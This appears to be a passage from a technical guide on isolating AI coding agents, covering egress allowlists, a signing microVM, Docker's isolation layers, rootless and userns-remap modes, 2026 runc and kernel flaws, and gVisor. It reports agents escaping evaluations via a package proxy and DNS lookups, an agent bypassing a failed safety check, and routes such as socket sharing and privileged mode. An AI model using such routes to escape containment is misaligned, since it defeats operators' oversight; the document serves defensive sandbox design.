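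More precise rules require the proxy to read the traffic. Encryption normally hides everything except the name of the server, so an ordinary proxy can't distinguish a download from an upload. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy for training sandboxes that decrypts each request, so its rules can depend on the path and on whether the request reads or writes. The proxy can also apply one policy while software sets up the sandbox and another once the agent starts. Before the agent runs its first command, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy. But some programs won't work through a proxy that decrypts their traffic.

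Every service that an allowlist permits becomes part of the sandbox's boundary, even if the list is precise. A package mirror, for example, stores copies of public software so that a sandbox can install packages without internet access. The mirror itself usually has internet access, which an agent can gain by exploiting a flaw in it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got out of an internal evaluation through a package proxy of this kind. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends securing such a proxy as if it faced the public internet. Operators should block functions that downloads never need, such as administration and token renewal, and let the proxy contact only the package registries it serves. They should also watch for unusual traffic, which is easier to spot on a package proxy than on other services because its normal traffic is repetitive.

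A permitted service can also connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. If two agents can write to the same code repository, a hijacked one can leave instructions there for the other. Docker makes stored service keys available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, though the user can restrict a key to one. Docker also has a shared folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load. A sandbox with write access to this folder can change what an agent in another sandbox later runs, and Docker says this puts participating sandboxes in the same trust boundary. Sandboxes get read-only access by default, and a user can exclude the folder from a sandbox.

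Allowlists can make agents less effective, but the best available experiment doesn't isolate their effect. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each. Under the strictest policy, the agents had an egress allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no root privileges. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible.

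Losing root seems to have reduced success more than the other restrictions did, at least for the two agents with intermediate results in a separate comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna, run in OpenAI's Codex, completed 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without root and 53.9% under the full policy. Grok 4.5, run in its own harness, completed 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9%. But the cost of running Grok 4.5 on the whole set rose from $46 to $82 to $123, so the network and file restrictions may have made it do more work for a similar success rate.

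### A microVM that signs for every exit

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) combines several of these controls in one open-source system. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card. The microVM's only connection to its host is vsock, a direct channel between the two. Commands from the host, network connections, keys, calls to the model and finished work all pass through it. A separate program, the signer, which the agent can't reach, applies a policy to each command, connection and file change, and signs a record of its decision. It also signs records of other events, such as each use of a key.

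When the agent asks to connect to a listed site, software on the host looks up the site's address and refuses private addresses and cloud metadata services. The signer then decides whether to allow the connection. If the site isn't on the list, a person on the host also has to approve it within two minutes. The host doesn't look up an unlisted name before that approval, because the lookup can carry data in the name. Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about an agent that used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox.

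Tracekit Box handles keys much as Docker does, but more strictly. If a custom placeholder appears in the wrong header, Docker sends it unchanged, whereas Tracekit Box blocks it on any connection it can read and records the attempt. It also won't start if it finds a bound key's value in the project files.

The finished work leaves the sandbox as a list of changes, and the host writes none of them to the project until the signer has allowed every file. Changes to files that run automatically, such as build workflows, need explicit consent. In Docker's default mode, by contrast, the agent edits the developer's files directly, including scripts that run when the developer next commits code.

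If the signer stops responding, the system refuses all further commands and connections. If it loses an important record, such as one of a key's use, it stops the microVM. At the end of a job, anyone with the exported record and its trust file can check that nobody has altered a signed entry.

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed. They took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM, but Ghosh didn't measure how much the controls slow an agent down. Automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record named only the approved one. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent told to escape.

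The signed record covers only what crosses the microVM's boundary. If a command starts a script that runs a hundred others inside the microVM, the record includes only the original command and whatever the others send out. Tracekit Box also restricts which sites an agent may contact but not what data it may send them. One of its optional allowlists includes a service that fetches Go packages from any address the caller names. Ghosh warns that an agent could use this service to pass data to an unlisted site, and the only remedy he offers is a shorter list.

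In the version Ghosh tested, the signer ran on the same computer and under the same user account as the main program, so another process under that account could have forged entries. The system also doesn't yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker, which runs the microVM, provides for its own process on the host.

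## What does a container isolate, and why is rootful Docker a weak boundary?

The controls on keys and network traffic work only while the agent's code stays inside its sandbox, which is often a Docker container. Docker creates a container by starting ordinary processes and having the kernel apply several separate restrictions to them, because Linux has no single container feature. Each restriction does one job and leaves gaps. In the usual set-up, known as rootful, Docker itself runs as root on the host, which adds further weaknesses.

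### The five restrictions

Namespaces control what a process can see. According to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a shared system resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. A process in a container has its own process list, file system and network connections, and it normally can't see or interfere with programs outside. But Docker lists the date and time and the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, as exceptions that Linux doesn't separate this way. Other restrictions have to protect them.

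Containers can contact each other even though each has its own network connection. Docker compares the containers on one host to physical machines connected to the same Ethernet switch. An operator who runs two analysis workers on one host may therefore need to put them on separate networks. Otherwise, if one worker is hijacked, it could try to attack the other.

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They keep a runaway program from bringing down the whole machine, but they don't stop one container from reading another's data.

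Linux capabilities divide root's power into parts, such as the power to load new code into the kernel or to set the clock. They are unrelated to Hardy's capabilities, which are references to particular objects. Docker gives a container only some of these powers by default, so a program running as root inside it can't mount a file system, for example. Some capabilities are much broader than others, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* suggests it could be called "the new root". Docker withholds it by default, but an operator who adds it to get one program working restores much of the power Docker removed.

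Seccomp filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". Many of the blocked calls also require a capability the container lacks, so the filter is partly a second check. The container can still make more than 250 system calls, and the kernel code behind any of them may have a flaw. Docker has blocked some calls because of known flaws, including those for io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, and for part of the kernel's cryptographic interface, which had a flaw catalogued in 2026. Operators get these protections only if they install the updated filter.

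Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux enforce an administrator's rules even on programs that run as root. An AppArmor profile can stop a program from writing to certain directories, and SELinux compares labels on processes and files. These modules protect only what somebody has written rules for. Docker's default AppArmor profile covers containers, not the daemon, which is the background service that creates them. A profile for the daemon exists, but Docker's packages for Debian-type systems don't install it.

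### How Docker starts a container

Several programs take part when a user starts a container in ordinary Docker:

1. The user types a command into the Docker client. The client runs with that user's own permissions.
2. The client sends a request through the Docker socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. Root owns this file, and members of a group called docker may also use it.
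3. The Docker daemon receives the request. It runs as root on the host. If necessary, it first downloads the image, a packaged file system that contains the program and everything it needs.
4. The daemon passes the job to containerd, another background service that runs as root on the host. It manages the container from start to finish.
5. containerd calls runc, which also runs as root on the host. runc has the kernel apply the restrictions and then starts the requested program.
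6. The program runs inside the container. By default it runs as root, with the reduced set of capabilities.

The step from containerd to runc is only a default, and Docker's *Alternative container runtimes* lists several replacements for runc.

Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. Unless the operator turns on user-number mapping, user 0 in the container is also user 0 on the host. McCune demonstrates this in *An Introduction to Docker Security* by starting a small web server in a container and listing the host's processes. The server appears under root. A second version, whose image specifies user 3456, appears under 3456.

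### A root daemon and a root user in the container

People often confuse the daemon's use of root with the container's. Setting a non-root user for the program in the container changes only the last step in the list, and the daemon still runs as root. User-number mapping makes the container's root an unprivileged user on the host, but Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* notes that the daemon keeps its root privileges in this mode. In rootless mode, neither the daemon nor the container has root on the host.

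Pasquini and colleagues saw little harm in running as root inside an otherwise secure worker, whereas Docker says the best way to prevent privilege-escalation attacks from within a container is to run its applications as unprivileged users. Both views are reasonable because they apply to different situations. While the isolation holds, root in the container has few special powers. If a flaw lets a process out, what it can do on the host depends partly on its user number. Root is user 0, which owns most of the host's system files, while an ordinary number such as 3456 probably owns nothing there.

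The user number can also matter even when the isolation works. If the operator gives the container write access to a host folder, root in the container can normally change files there that belong to the host's root.

### Why access to the socket amounts to root

By default, the Docker daemon accepts every command from anyone who can use its socket. McCune notes that Docker supports plugins that check what each user may do, but few operators use them. Like an action broker, the daemon is a privileged component that accepts structured requests, but by default it has no policy restricting them.

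A caller can use one of those requests to share a host directory with a new container. Docker acknowledges that the caller can choose any directory, including the whole file system, and that the container can then change the files in it. The caller may not have permission to access those files, but the daemon does. This makes the daemon a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, even though the daemon is working as designed.

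Docker's installation guide warns that the docker group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Many developers join this group to avoid typing an administrator's password before each Docker command. Membership is a form of ambient authority, because every process in the user's login session can use the Docker socket. If a developer in the group starts an unsandboxed coding agent from a terminal, the agent can become root on that machine, even though it runs as an ordinary user and has no administrator password.

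To reduce this exposure, the same guide describes a setup in which the user stays out of the group and enters a password to open a special shell. Only programs started from that shell can use the socket, which would keep an agent in another terminal away from Docker by default. But Docker warns that this isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user, which could alter the user's shell settings and wait for the password. A background program started in the special shell also keeps its access after the user closes the shell.

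Some operators also let the daemon accept requests over a network so that they can manage it from another computer. Docker advises them to require certificates, because a firewall that blocks other machines may not block containers on the same host. An agent with general network access could then reach the daemon without having been given the socket.

### Root software that handles the container's files

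The daemon, containerd and runc all process material that an attacker may have prepared. An image is a file system that somebody else built, and Docker lists image loading among the inputs that could be used to attack the daemon. Since version 1.3.2, Docker has unpacked images in a separate process with a restricted view of the file system. Since version 1.10.0, it has identified images by a checksum of their contents, which makes it harder to substitute one image for another. Operators can also configure Docker to refuse images that lack an approved signature. Signature checks are less useful when an agent builds its own images, because the agent decides what goes into them.

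The host remains exposed after the container starts. A harness may run a new command in the container for every tool call and copy finished files out at the end. Each time, root software on the host handles a file system that untrusted code has had time to rearrange. In one common class of flaw, this software follows a path or link that the container controls, and so reads or writes something on the host. Researchers disclosed several flaws of this kind in runc in 2025. Updates fix known flaws, and starting a new container for each task gives hostile code less time to prepare.

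### One kernel for every container

Containers share the host's kernel, so a process that exploits a serious kernel flaw through a permitted system call may be able to take over the kernel. None of the five restrictions would then hold, because the kernel enforces all of them.

Docker blocked io_uring and part of the kernel's cryptographic interface because of flaws that containers could reach through system calls Docker had allowed. Those flaws were outside the code for namespaces, which Docker argues is mature because many production systems have used it since 2008. That record gives some reassurance about namespaces but little about the rest of the kernel. A container still uses the host's kernel when it runs as a non-root user or under a rootless daemon. gVisor and microVMs address this by putting another kernel between the program and the host's.

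### What a count of vulnerabilities can show

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 Docker vulnerabilities over ten years in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known security flaws. Five of them score above 9.0 on CVSS, a severity scale that runs to 10. The paper counts one vulnerability for containers whose kernel runs as an ordinary program, such as gVisor.

Docker has averaged nearly four flaws a year, which is good evidence that operators need to keep it up to date and should expect more. The counts are much weaker evidence that gVisor is 37 times safer than Docker. Lu and colleagues give no counting method with these figures, and "Docker" could mean the daemon alone or also include runc, containerd and the desktop product. A catalogued flaw may let an attacker crash a service but not escape a container. Docker also has more users than gVisor, so more people have had reason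 to look for its flaws, and gVisor has been public only since 2018.

The count may also leave out the most important problems. The catalogue generally lists a Linux kernel flaw under Linux, even if it allows an escape from a Docker container. Sharing the Docker socket with an agent is a serious weakness, but it will never get a CVE number because the software is working as documented. The count also doesn't show how long each flaw remained unpatched on a given machine, which depends mostly on how quickly the operator installs updates.

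### Why agents make these weaknesses more serious

Docker considers its containers "by default, quite secure", especially when the processes in them don't run as root. This is a fair description for a company's own web server, because the company chose the code and an attacker has to find a flaw in the server before attacking the container. An agent's container is meant to run newly written code. If the model follows an attacker's planted instruction, the attacker can attack the container boundary without first finding such a flaw.

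Lu and colleagues add that a malicious web page might give the agent a detailed description of a Docker flaw that nobody has fixed yet. They design their own sandbox on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every agent will eventually turn malicious and be capable of sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. There is a risk even under milder assumptions. One of the agents in Anthropic's examples got around a failed safety check without any attacker's help, and an agent that does this may also treat a container's restrictions as an obstacle to its task.

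Agents also often need Docker. A coding agent may have to build an image of the app it is writing, or start the app with a database to test it. If the agent is itself in a container, it usually has no Docker daemon to use, and its operator may be tempted by two shortcuts.

One shortcut is to share the host's Docker socket with the agent's container. Docker has a command-line option that shares both the socket and the login details it requires. The agent can then ask the host's Docker daemon to start a new container without the restrictions on the agent's current one, so its current container no longer confines it. Making the socket read-only prevents the agent from replacing the socket file but doesn't stop it from sending requests through the socket.

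The other shortcut is privileged mode, which Docker provides for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker. It gives the container every capability and access to all of the host's devices, and it turns off the default seccomp filter and the AppArmor and SELinux restrictions. Docker warns that a container in this mode "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. Red Hat explains that the option removes restrictions but can't give a process more rights than the user who launched it. That limit offers little protection in rootful Docker, where root launches the container's process.

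Both shortcuts usually give the agent far more than it needs. If a program fails because it lacks one capability, Docker recommends adding that capability instead of using privileged mode. An agent that needs a Docker daemon can have its own. Docker Sandboxes runs a separate Docker Engine inside each agent's microVM, so the agent can build images and start containers without connecting to the host's daemon. However, some tool servers that a user connects through Docker's MCP gateway run on the host, and a server that starts a container there uses the host's Docker.

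An action broker could also hold the socket for the agent. It might offer two typed actions, one to build an image from the project folder and one to run the tests in that image, and set every other option itself. Docker similarly advises anyone whose web service creates containers on request to check the parameters very carefully, so that a malicious user can't create arbitrary containers. A broker like this suits an agent that only has to run tests. An agent asked to fix the container configuration would need many more options, each with its own rule.

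### Hardening a container

Docker has options that tighten a container beyond its defaults. Most of them remove something that agents sometimes need.

| Option | What it removes | What an agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all capabilities and add back only those needed | The special powers that root still has inside the container | Installers that change who owns a file |
| No new privileges | Ways to gain rights by running programs such as sudo | Installing software through sudo |
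| Read-only file system | Changes to the container's own programs and settings | Installing packages, and programs that save files in unexpected places |
| No network | Leaks over the network, and attacks on other containers and services | Downloads and web pages |
| Non-root user | Root's rights over files in shared folders, and on the host after an escape | Installing software for the whole system |
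| Limits on memory and processes | The ability to exhaust the host's resources | Very large builds |

Docker recommends removing every capability that a program doesn't need. According to Red Hat, a process can't regain a capability that Docker dropped before the container started, even by running a program that would normally grant it extra rights.

Other options are easier to misjudge. A read-only file system doesn't cover a project folder that the operator has shared for writing, so the agent can still change the scripts there. Docker also has two ways to limit the number of processes, one of which counts all of a user's processes rather than those of a single container. In Docker's own example, an operator sets this limit to three and starts four containers under the same user, and the fourth fails. If several workers share a user ID, one of them could use up the limit and keep the others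 from starting. The per-container limit avoids this.

The experiment by Davidovich and colleagues suggests that an agent without root is likely to complete fewer tasks. The operator can reduce this loss by using root and a network connection to install the project's compilers and packages while building the image, then running the agent from that image without root or network access. This works well when the project's requirements are known. If the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package, someone has to rebuild the image or let the agent request the package through a broker.

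These options restrict the process in the container but don't reduce the daemon's privileges. Even in a container with no capabilities, no network and a read-only file system, a process that can access the Docker socket can use the daemon to start another container without those restrictions.

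## How much safer is rootless Docker, and what does it cost?

With Docker's user-number mapping, called userns-remap, containers run without root's privileges, but the daemon keeps them. In rootless mode, neither has them, because an ordinary user starts the daemon. According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, the purpose is to reduce the harm from flaws in the daemon and in the runtime, the software that starts containers.

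Both modes depend on user namespaces, a Linux feature that maps user IDs inside a container to different IDs on the host. A user namespace also lets an ordinary user act as root within it. According to Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces*, this pseudo-root can create its own networks and view of the file system, but gains no power over other users' files or processes.

Rootless mode still relies on root privileges for some of its setup. Most container images use several user IDs, and Linux doesn't let an ordinary user claim IDs beyond their own. Two small helper programs with extra privileges, newuidmap and newgidmap, map the container's IDs to spare IDs on the host, after checking a list of the spare IDs the administrator has assigned to each user.

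### Who the container's users are on the host

Docker's documentation uses the example of testuser, who has user ID 1001 and whom the administrator has assigned 65,536 spare IDs, called subordinate IDs, from 231072 to 296607. Docker's *UID/GID mapping* gives a different rule for each mode. Under userns-remap, container user n becomes host user 231072 + n. In rootless mode, container user 0 becomes testuser, who runs Docker, and every other container user n becomes host user 231072 + (n − 1).

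| Set-up | Who runs the daemon | Container user 0 (root) on the host | Container user 1 on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Docker | root | 0 (root) | 1 |
| userns-remap | root | 231072 | 231073 |
| Rootless mode | 1001 | 1001 | 231072 |

Host user 231072 is therefore root in a userns-remap container but user 1 in a rootless one. If an operator changes modes and keeps the same shared folders, files that belonged to the container's root will belong to a different user.

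### What an escaped process can reach

If a root process escapes its container without also taking over the kernel, in ordinary Docker it runs as the host's root user. Under userns-remap it runs as user 231072, which belongs to no real account and, according to Docker, has no privileges on the host.

In rootless mode, the process runs as user 1001. If that is a developer's everyday account, the process may be able to read the developer's SSH keys, source code and saved browser sessions, and change the files that run at the next login. It can't alter system files or read other users' private files, but on a laptop most of what an attacker would want is probably in the developer's own account. By this measure alone, userns-remap protects the developer better than rootless mode does.

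The remedy is to run rootless Docker from a dedicated account that holds no keys or personal files and doesn't belong to the docker group, so an escaped process gets only what the operator has put in that account. Running the program in the container as a non-root user also helps. For example, container user 1000 maps to host user 232071, which owns none of testuser's files.

Neither mode separates workers from each other after a container escape, because a daemon maps user IDs the same way for all its containers. Root in every worker is therefore the same user on the host. An operator who wants that separation can give each worker its own account, daemon and range of subordinate IDs. Docker warns that these ranges must not overlap, because an overlap could let a process gain access to another namespace.

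Rootless mode also makes the Docker socket less dangerous, because access to testuser's rootless socket gives an agent testuser's privileges rather than root's. The agent can still use the socket to start a container that mounts testuser's home folder, so an operator shouldn't pass this socket into a sandbox either.

Installing rootless Docker doesn't remove the ordinary system-wide daemon, so Docker recommends shutting that daemon down and deleting its socket. If it keeps running and the user is still in the docker group, an unsandboxed agent can use it instead of the rootless one.

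### Flaws in Docker's own software

The best evidence for rootless mode comes from flaws in programs that ordinary Docker runs as root. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three such flaws in runc. While runc was setting up a container, an attacker could use files they controlled to misdirect it into writing data to files that control the host's kernel, and so break out of the container.

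In two of the flaws, the container gained write access to those files. The kernel protects them with ordinary file permissions, which let the host's root user write to them. Sarai therefore lists two mitigations for operators who can't update immediately. One is to use a user namespace that excludes the host's root user, which both userns-remap and rootless mode provide. The other is to run the container's program as a non-root user and block the usual ways of regaining root.

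The third flaw let an attacker choose where runc wrote. Remapping the container's user IDs with userns-remap doesn't help, because runc still runs as root on the host. Sarai recommends rootless containers, which would block most of the unintended writes because runc would lack permission to make them. Of the three set-ups, only rootless mode gave substantial protection against all three flaws.

Security modules were less dependable. The default AppArmor profile blocked only one of the first two flaws, and SELinux blocked only the other. The third flaw let an attacker turn off both modules' restrictions on the container, so an attacker who combined the flaws could get past either module.

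The attacks required a container with unusual file system settings, so operators who ran only trusted images weren't at risk. But a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image, can include such settings, so a coding agent that built an image from a stranger's repository would have been exposed. Sarai rated each flaw 7.3 out of 10 for runc alone, and expected a much higher rating for systems such as Docker that accept requests over a network. Docker released the fixes in version 28.5.2 on the day of the disclosure.

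Docker has since fixed similar flaws in its daemon, including three in May 2026 in `docker cp`, the command that copies files into and out of a container. One let a malicious container run a program of its choice as the host's root user, and another let it create files anywhere on the host. In November, Docker fixed a flaw that let copied files change a host folder the operator had shared as read-only.

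A harness may use this command to collect an agent's finished work. With userns-remap, a root daemon does the copying. In rootless mode, the daemon has only testuser's rights, so the same mistakes should do no more damage than testuser could.

### The kernel flaws of 2026

Rootless mode can't offer the same protection against kernel flaws, because the kernel enforces the difference between user 1001 and root. Between April and July 2026, researchers disclosed several serious kernel flaws that let ordinary users become root.

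| Flaw and month of disclosure | Part of the kernel | Does turning off unprivileged user namespaces block it? | Effect of rootless mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, April | Cryptographic interface | No | No protection, and one of Docker's own defences is missing |
| Dirty Frag, first flaw, May | IPsec, used for encrypted connections | Yes | Operator can't use this workaround |
| Dirty Frag, second flaw, May | RxRPC, used by a network file system | No | No difference |
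| Fragnesia, May | IPsec | Yes | Operator can't use this workaround |
| CVE-2026-53362, July | IPv6 networking | Yes | Operator can't use this workaround |

The last column follows from what each flaw requires, since none of the vendors' bulletins reports a test of rootless Docker.

Copy Fail let any process with access to one part of the kernel's cryptographic interface alter the host's cached copies of files. Docker (2026) explains that all containers share this cache, so an attack from one container could affect the host and its other containers. The attacker needed no special privileges, so making the container's root user an ordinary user on the host didn't help.

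Docker's stopgap worked less well in rootless mode. The first version, a stricter seccomp filter, broke many 32-bit programs. Docker replaced it with a narrower filter and added AppArmor and SELinux rules to close a route that seccomp couldn't block selectively. Rootless Docker doesn't support AppArmor, so on hosts that rely on it, such as Ubuntu, that route remained open to rootless containers until the operator updated the kernel.

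Dirty Frag consists of two independent flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43284 kernel* (2026) notes that one, in IPsec, affects systems that let ordinary users create user namespaces, while the other affects distributions with RxRPC enabled, such as Ubuntu. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) warned that the flaws might also help code escape from a container, though nobody had yet published a demonstration. Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) gave the same warning about a related flaw that the same kernel update fixes.

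Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) offers two workarounds for the IPsec flaws. An operator can block the affected kernel modules, which breaks IPsec connections, or turn off unprivileged user namespaces, which may break rootless containers. An operator who runs rootless Docker and doesn't use IPsec could therefore block the modules and keep the containers running. Peles (2026), of the security company JFrog, describes similar workarounds for DirtyClone, a later flaw in the same family.

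Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warns that CVE-2026-53362 could let a user inside a container escape, bypass SELinux and become root on the host. The attacker must be able to create a network namespace, which Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users do through user namespaces. Red Hat's only workaround is to turn off user namespaces, and it tells operators who need rootless containers to prioritize the kernel update instead. CIQ, another Linux vendor, warns that the workaround breaks rootless Docker as well as Podman, a similar tool. UW–Madison also recommends temporarily turning off user namespaces, both for this flaw and for a matching one in the older IPv4 code.

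Rootless mode thus made no difference to some of these flaws and made others harder to guard against. The added exposure depends on the host. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 allows unprivileged user namespaces by default, so a machine running ordinary Docker was also vulnerable unless someone had turned them off. Rootless mode added exposure on machines where the administrator would otherwise have turned them off, either beforehand or in response to the warning.

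A process inside a rootless container may also be less able to exploit these flaws than a program outside it, because Docker's default seccomp filter stays active in rootless mode and blocks the system calls that create new namespaces. The extra risk would then come mostly from programs outside containers and from containers whose operator has turned the filter off. But the vendors don't list this filter as a remedy, so it isn't a reason to delay a kernel update.

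### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

These cases illustrate a long-standing objection to rootless containers. Some kernel code, such as the code for configuring networks, used to be available only to root. A flaw there mattered little, because anyone who could reach it already controlled the machine. User namespaces let an ordinary user act as root in a private area and reach much of that code, so many more programs can now exploit the same flaws.

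Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has by default blocked unprivileged programs from creating user namespaces unless an AppArmor profile allows it. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that the policy exists because attackers have repeatedly used unprivileged user namespaces to exploit kernel flaws. Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways to bypass the restriction under certain circumstances, and Ubuntu plans to tighten the rules further.

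Supporters of rootless mode can answer that an administrator needn't open the feature to every program. Docker's *Troubleshooting* describes an AppArmor profile that exempts rootlesskit, the program that sets up the namespace for rootless Docker. Ubuntu includes the profile when a user installs the standard package. Other programs remain restricted, although the Qualys findings suggest that a determined attacker may be able to get round the restriction.

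They can also point out that avoiding unprivileged user namespaces usually means keeping a root daemon, which has had serious flaws too. A host that stops ordinary users from creating namespaces would still have been vulnerable to Copy Fail and the RxRPC flaw, and its root daemon to the flaws in runc and `docker cp`.

In the 2026 disclosures, the vendors and researchers above describe seven kernel flaws, counting DirtyClone and the IPv4 flaw. Turning off unprivileged user namespaces was at least a partial workaround for five of them, so the objection isn't just theoretical. But the sample is small, and it consists of well-publicised flaws, several of them closely related, so it doesn't give a reliable rate. No comparable count exists of attacks on real systems that rootless mode stopped or made possible.

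Userns-remap avoids part of the dilemma because a root daemon creates the namespaces, so ordinary users don't need permission to create them. It can therefore run on Ubuntu without an exception. Red Hat's stricter workaround sets the number of user namespaces anyone may create to zero, including root, so it should also stop userns-remap from working.

Which set-up is safer depends mainly on what else runs on the host. On a machine used only to run agents, nearly all the untrusted code is already in containers. Rootless mode protects against flaws in the daemon, and few other programs can exploit user namespaces. On a server where many people log in and run their own code, allowing all of them to use user namespaces is a greater risk. In either case, the operator has to install kernel updates quickly because a kernel flaw can defeat all three set-ups. Giving each agent a separate kernel addresses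 that problem more directly.

### What rootless mode costs today

Rootless mode used to have more restrictions, so older advice can be misleading. Docker's current documentation still lists AppArmor, overlay networks and checkpoints as unsupported. An overlay network connects containers on different machines, so its absence matters only if workers are spread across several hosts. A checkpoint saves a running container so that it can resume later.

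Rootless Docker can limit memory, processor time and the number of processes only if the host uses systemd and version 2 of control groups. On a host with version 1, it ignores the options that set these limits. An operator might believe that an analysis worker is limited to two gigabytes of memory when it can use everything available to the account, so it's worth testing a limit before relying on it.

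Rootless networking is slower because the traffic normally passes through an ordinary program instead of the kernel's network code. Docker rates outgoing traffic as slow with all the standard drivers, although connections to a container's published ports are fast with the default settings. The slowdown will probably affect an agent that downloads large packages more than one that mainly exchanges text with its model. Two experimental drivers are faster, but one needs a privileged helper and the other a custom seccomp profile, so the operator gives up some protection to use them.

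Rootless Docker also has smaller restrictions. A rootless container can't use host ports below 1024, including those web servers traditionally use, unless the administrator changes a setting. The usual storage system, overlay2, needs Linux 5.11 or later in rootless mode. Some images fail to download if the user has too few subordinate IDs, though 65,536 are enough for most.

Docker Engine 29.5, released in May 2026, removed two other limitations. Before this version, the whole rootless daemon ran inside a private network, so the host couldn't directly reach a container's address, and a container started with the "host network" option got only that private network. Direct access and host networking now work as they do in ordinary Docker. The release's new default network driver, gvisor-tap-vsock, doesn't give containers gVisor's separate kernel, despite its name.

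The change to the host network option weakens security because a container that uses the option can now reach services on the host that the private network used to block. Docker suggests the option as a way around slow networking but warns that sharing the host's network may be undesirable for security. For an agent, using the option would also bypass controls that depend on the container having its own network, so an operator should check old configurations for it before upgrading.

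In *Rootless Docker not working after update to version 29.5.0*, a discussion on Docker's forum, a user of the previous network driver could no longer connect to the daemon after the upgrade, and another setting apparently fixed the problem. A later release restored containers' access to Amazon's metadata service under the new driver. That service can supply credentials, so an operator running agents on Amazon's machines should block access to it unless the agents need it.

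Userns-remap has different drawbacks. Turning it on hides all existing images and containers, so Docker recommends enabling it on a new installation. Containers can't share the host's network or process list, and a privileged container must run without the user-number translation. The operator must also set permissions on shared folders in advance, because user 231072 can't normally write to a developer's files.

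### Podman

Podman runs the same images as Docker but has no central daemon, so an agent won't find one running permanently as root. Each command starts containers with the rights of the user who runs it, so an ordinary user gets rootless containers without setting up a service first.

By default, rootless Podman translates user numbers the same way rootless Docker does, so the container's root user is the person who started it. Podman's "nomap" mode leaves this person's number out of the container. Red Hat's *rootless podman user namespace modes* shows that the container's root user then becomes the first subordinate number, and can reach the person's files only if they are open to everyone. For testuser that number would be 231072, the same as under userns-remap, but Podman doesn't need a root daemon. Nomap therefore suits a worker that doesn't need to edit the developer's files directly.

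Like rootless Docker, Podman depends on user namespaces, so the workarounds for the 2026 kernel flaws break it too. It often uses a different runtime, crun, but Sarai believed that crun had flaws similar to those in runc. Switching from Docker to Podman removes the daemon but leaves other code that can fail, including the kernel and the container runtime.

### Does root inside a worker matter?

Pasquini and colleagues think root inside an otherwise secure worker hardly matters, which seems to conflict with Sarai's advice on the runc flaws. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about the container.

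Pasquini and colleagues have in mind a disposable worker with no secrets and no special capabilities. But they tested systems whose workers had extra capabilities, and they write that running as root in those systems "further thins the separation between the attacker and the host".

The runc flaws show that the design argument also depends on runc working correctly. In ordinary Docker, running a worker as root would have made two of the escapes possible even if the worker had no secrets, no extra capabilities and no access to the Docker socket. The two positions agree only if running containers without a user namespace counts as insecure in itself. According to Sarai, the developers of LXC, another container system, consider such containers fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

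With userns-remap, root inside the worker matters much less, because an escaped process runs under a host user ID that owns almost nothing. In rootless mode, the container's root user is the host account that runs Docker, so root matters if that account holds anything of value. Pasquini and colleagues' argument holds fairly well for a dedicated account with nothing else in it. In all three set-ups, running the worker as a non-root user makes little difference against a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail, which any unprivileged user could exploit.

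Davidovich and colleagues found that agents tend to complete fewer tasks without root, which gives operators a practical reason to prefer a user namespace over a ban on root. Under userns-remap or rootless mode, an agent can still be root inside its container and install most packages there, but it has only an ordinary user's privileges on the host.

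## When does an agent need its own kernel?

A program in a rootless container still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, and it can crash that kernel without attacking it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran a text search over every directory in its container. The search read a special file containing information about the kernel's memory, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a crash like this stops one virtual machine and not the physical server.

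An operator can keep a program's system calls away from the host's kernel in two ways. gVisor handles the calls in an ordinary program that does a kernel's job, while a virtual machine runs a complete second kernel on simulated hardware.

### gVisor

The central part of gVisor is a program called the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry intercepts every system call from the sandboxed program and never passes one through to the host. If the program starts a process or asks for memory, the Sentry does the work itself. If the program reads a file stored on the host, the Sentry makes its own request to the host's kernel. A helper process called the Gofer manages the container's files and gives the Sentry access to particular ones.

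An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in the Sentry first. The Sentry is written in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors found in C programs such as Linux. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a host process with few rights. A seccomp filter restricts the system calls that process can make, and in stricter configurations the process can't open files or create network sockets. To escape, the attacker then needs another flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says that an escape usually requires several exploits in a row.

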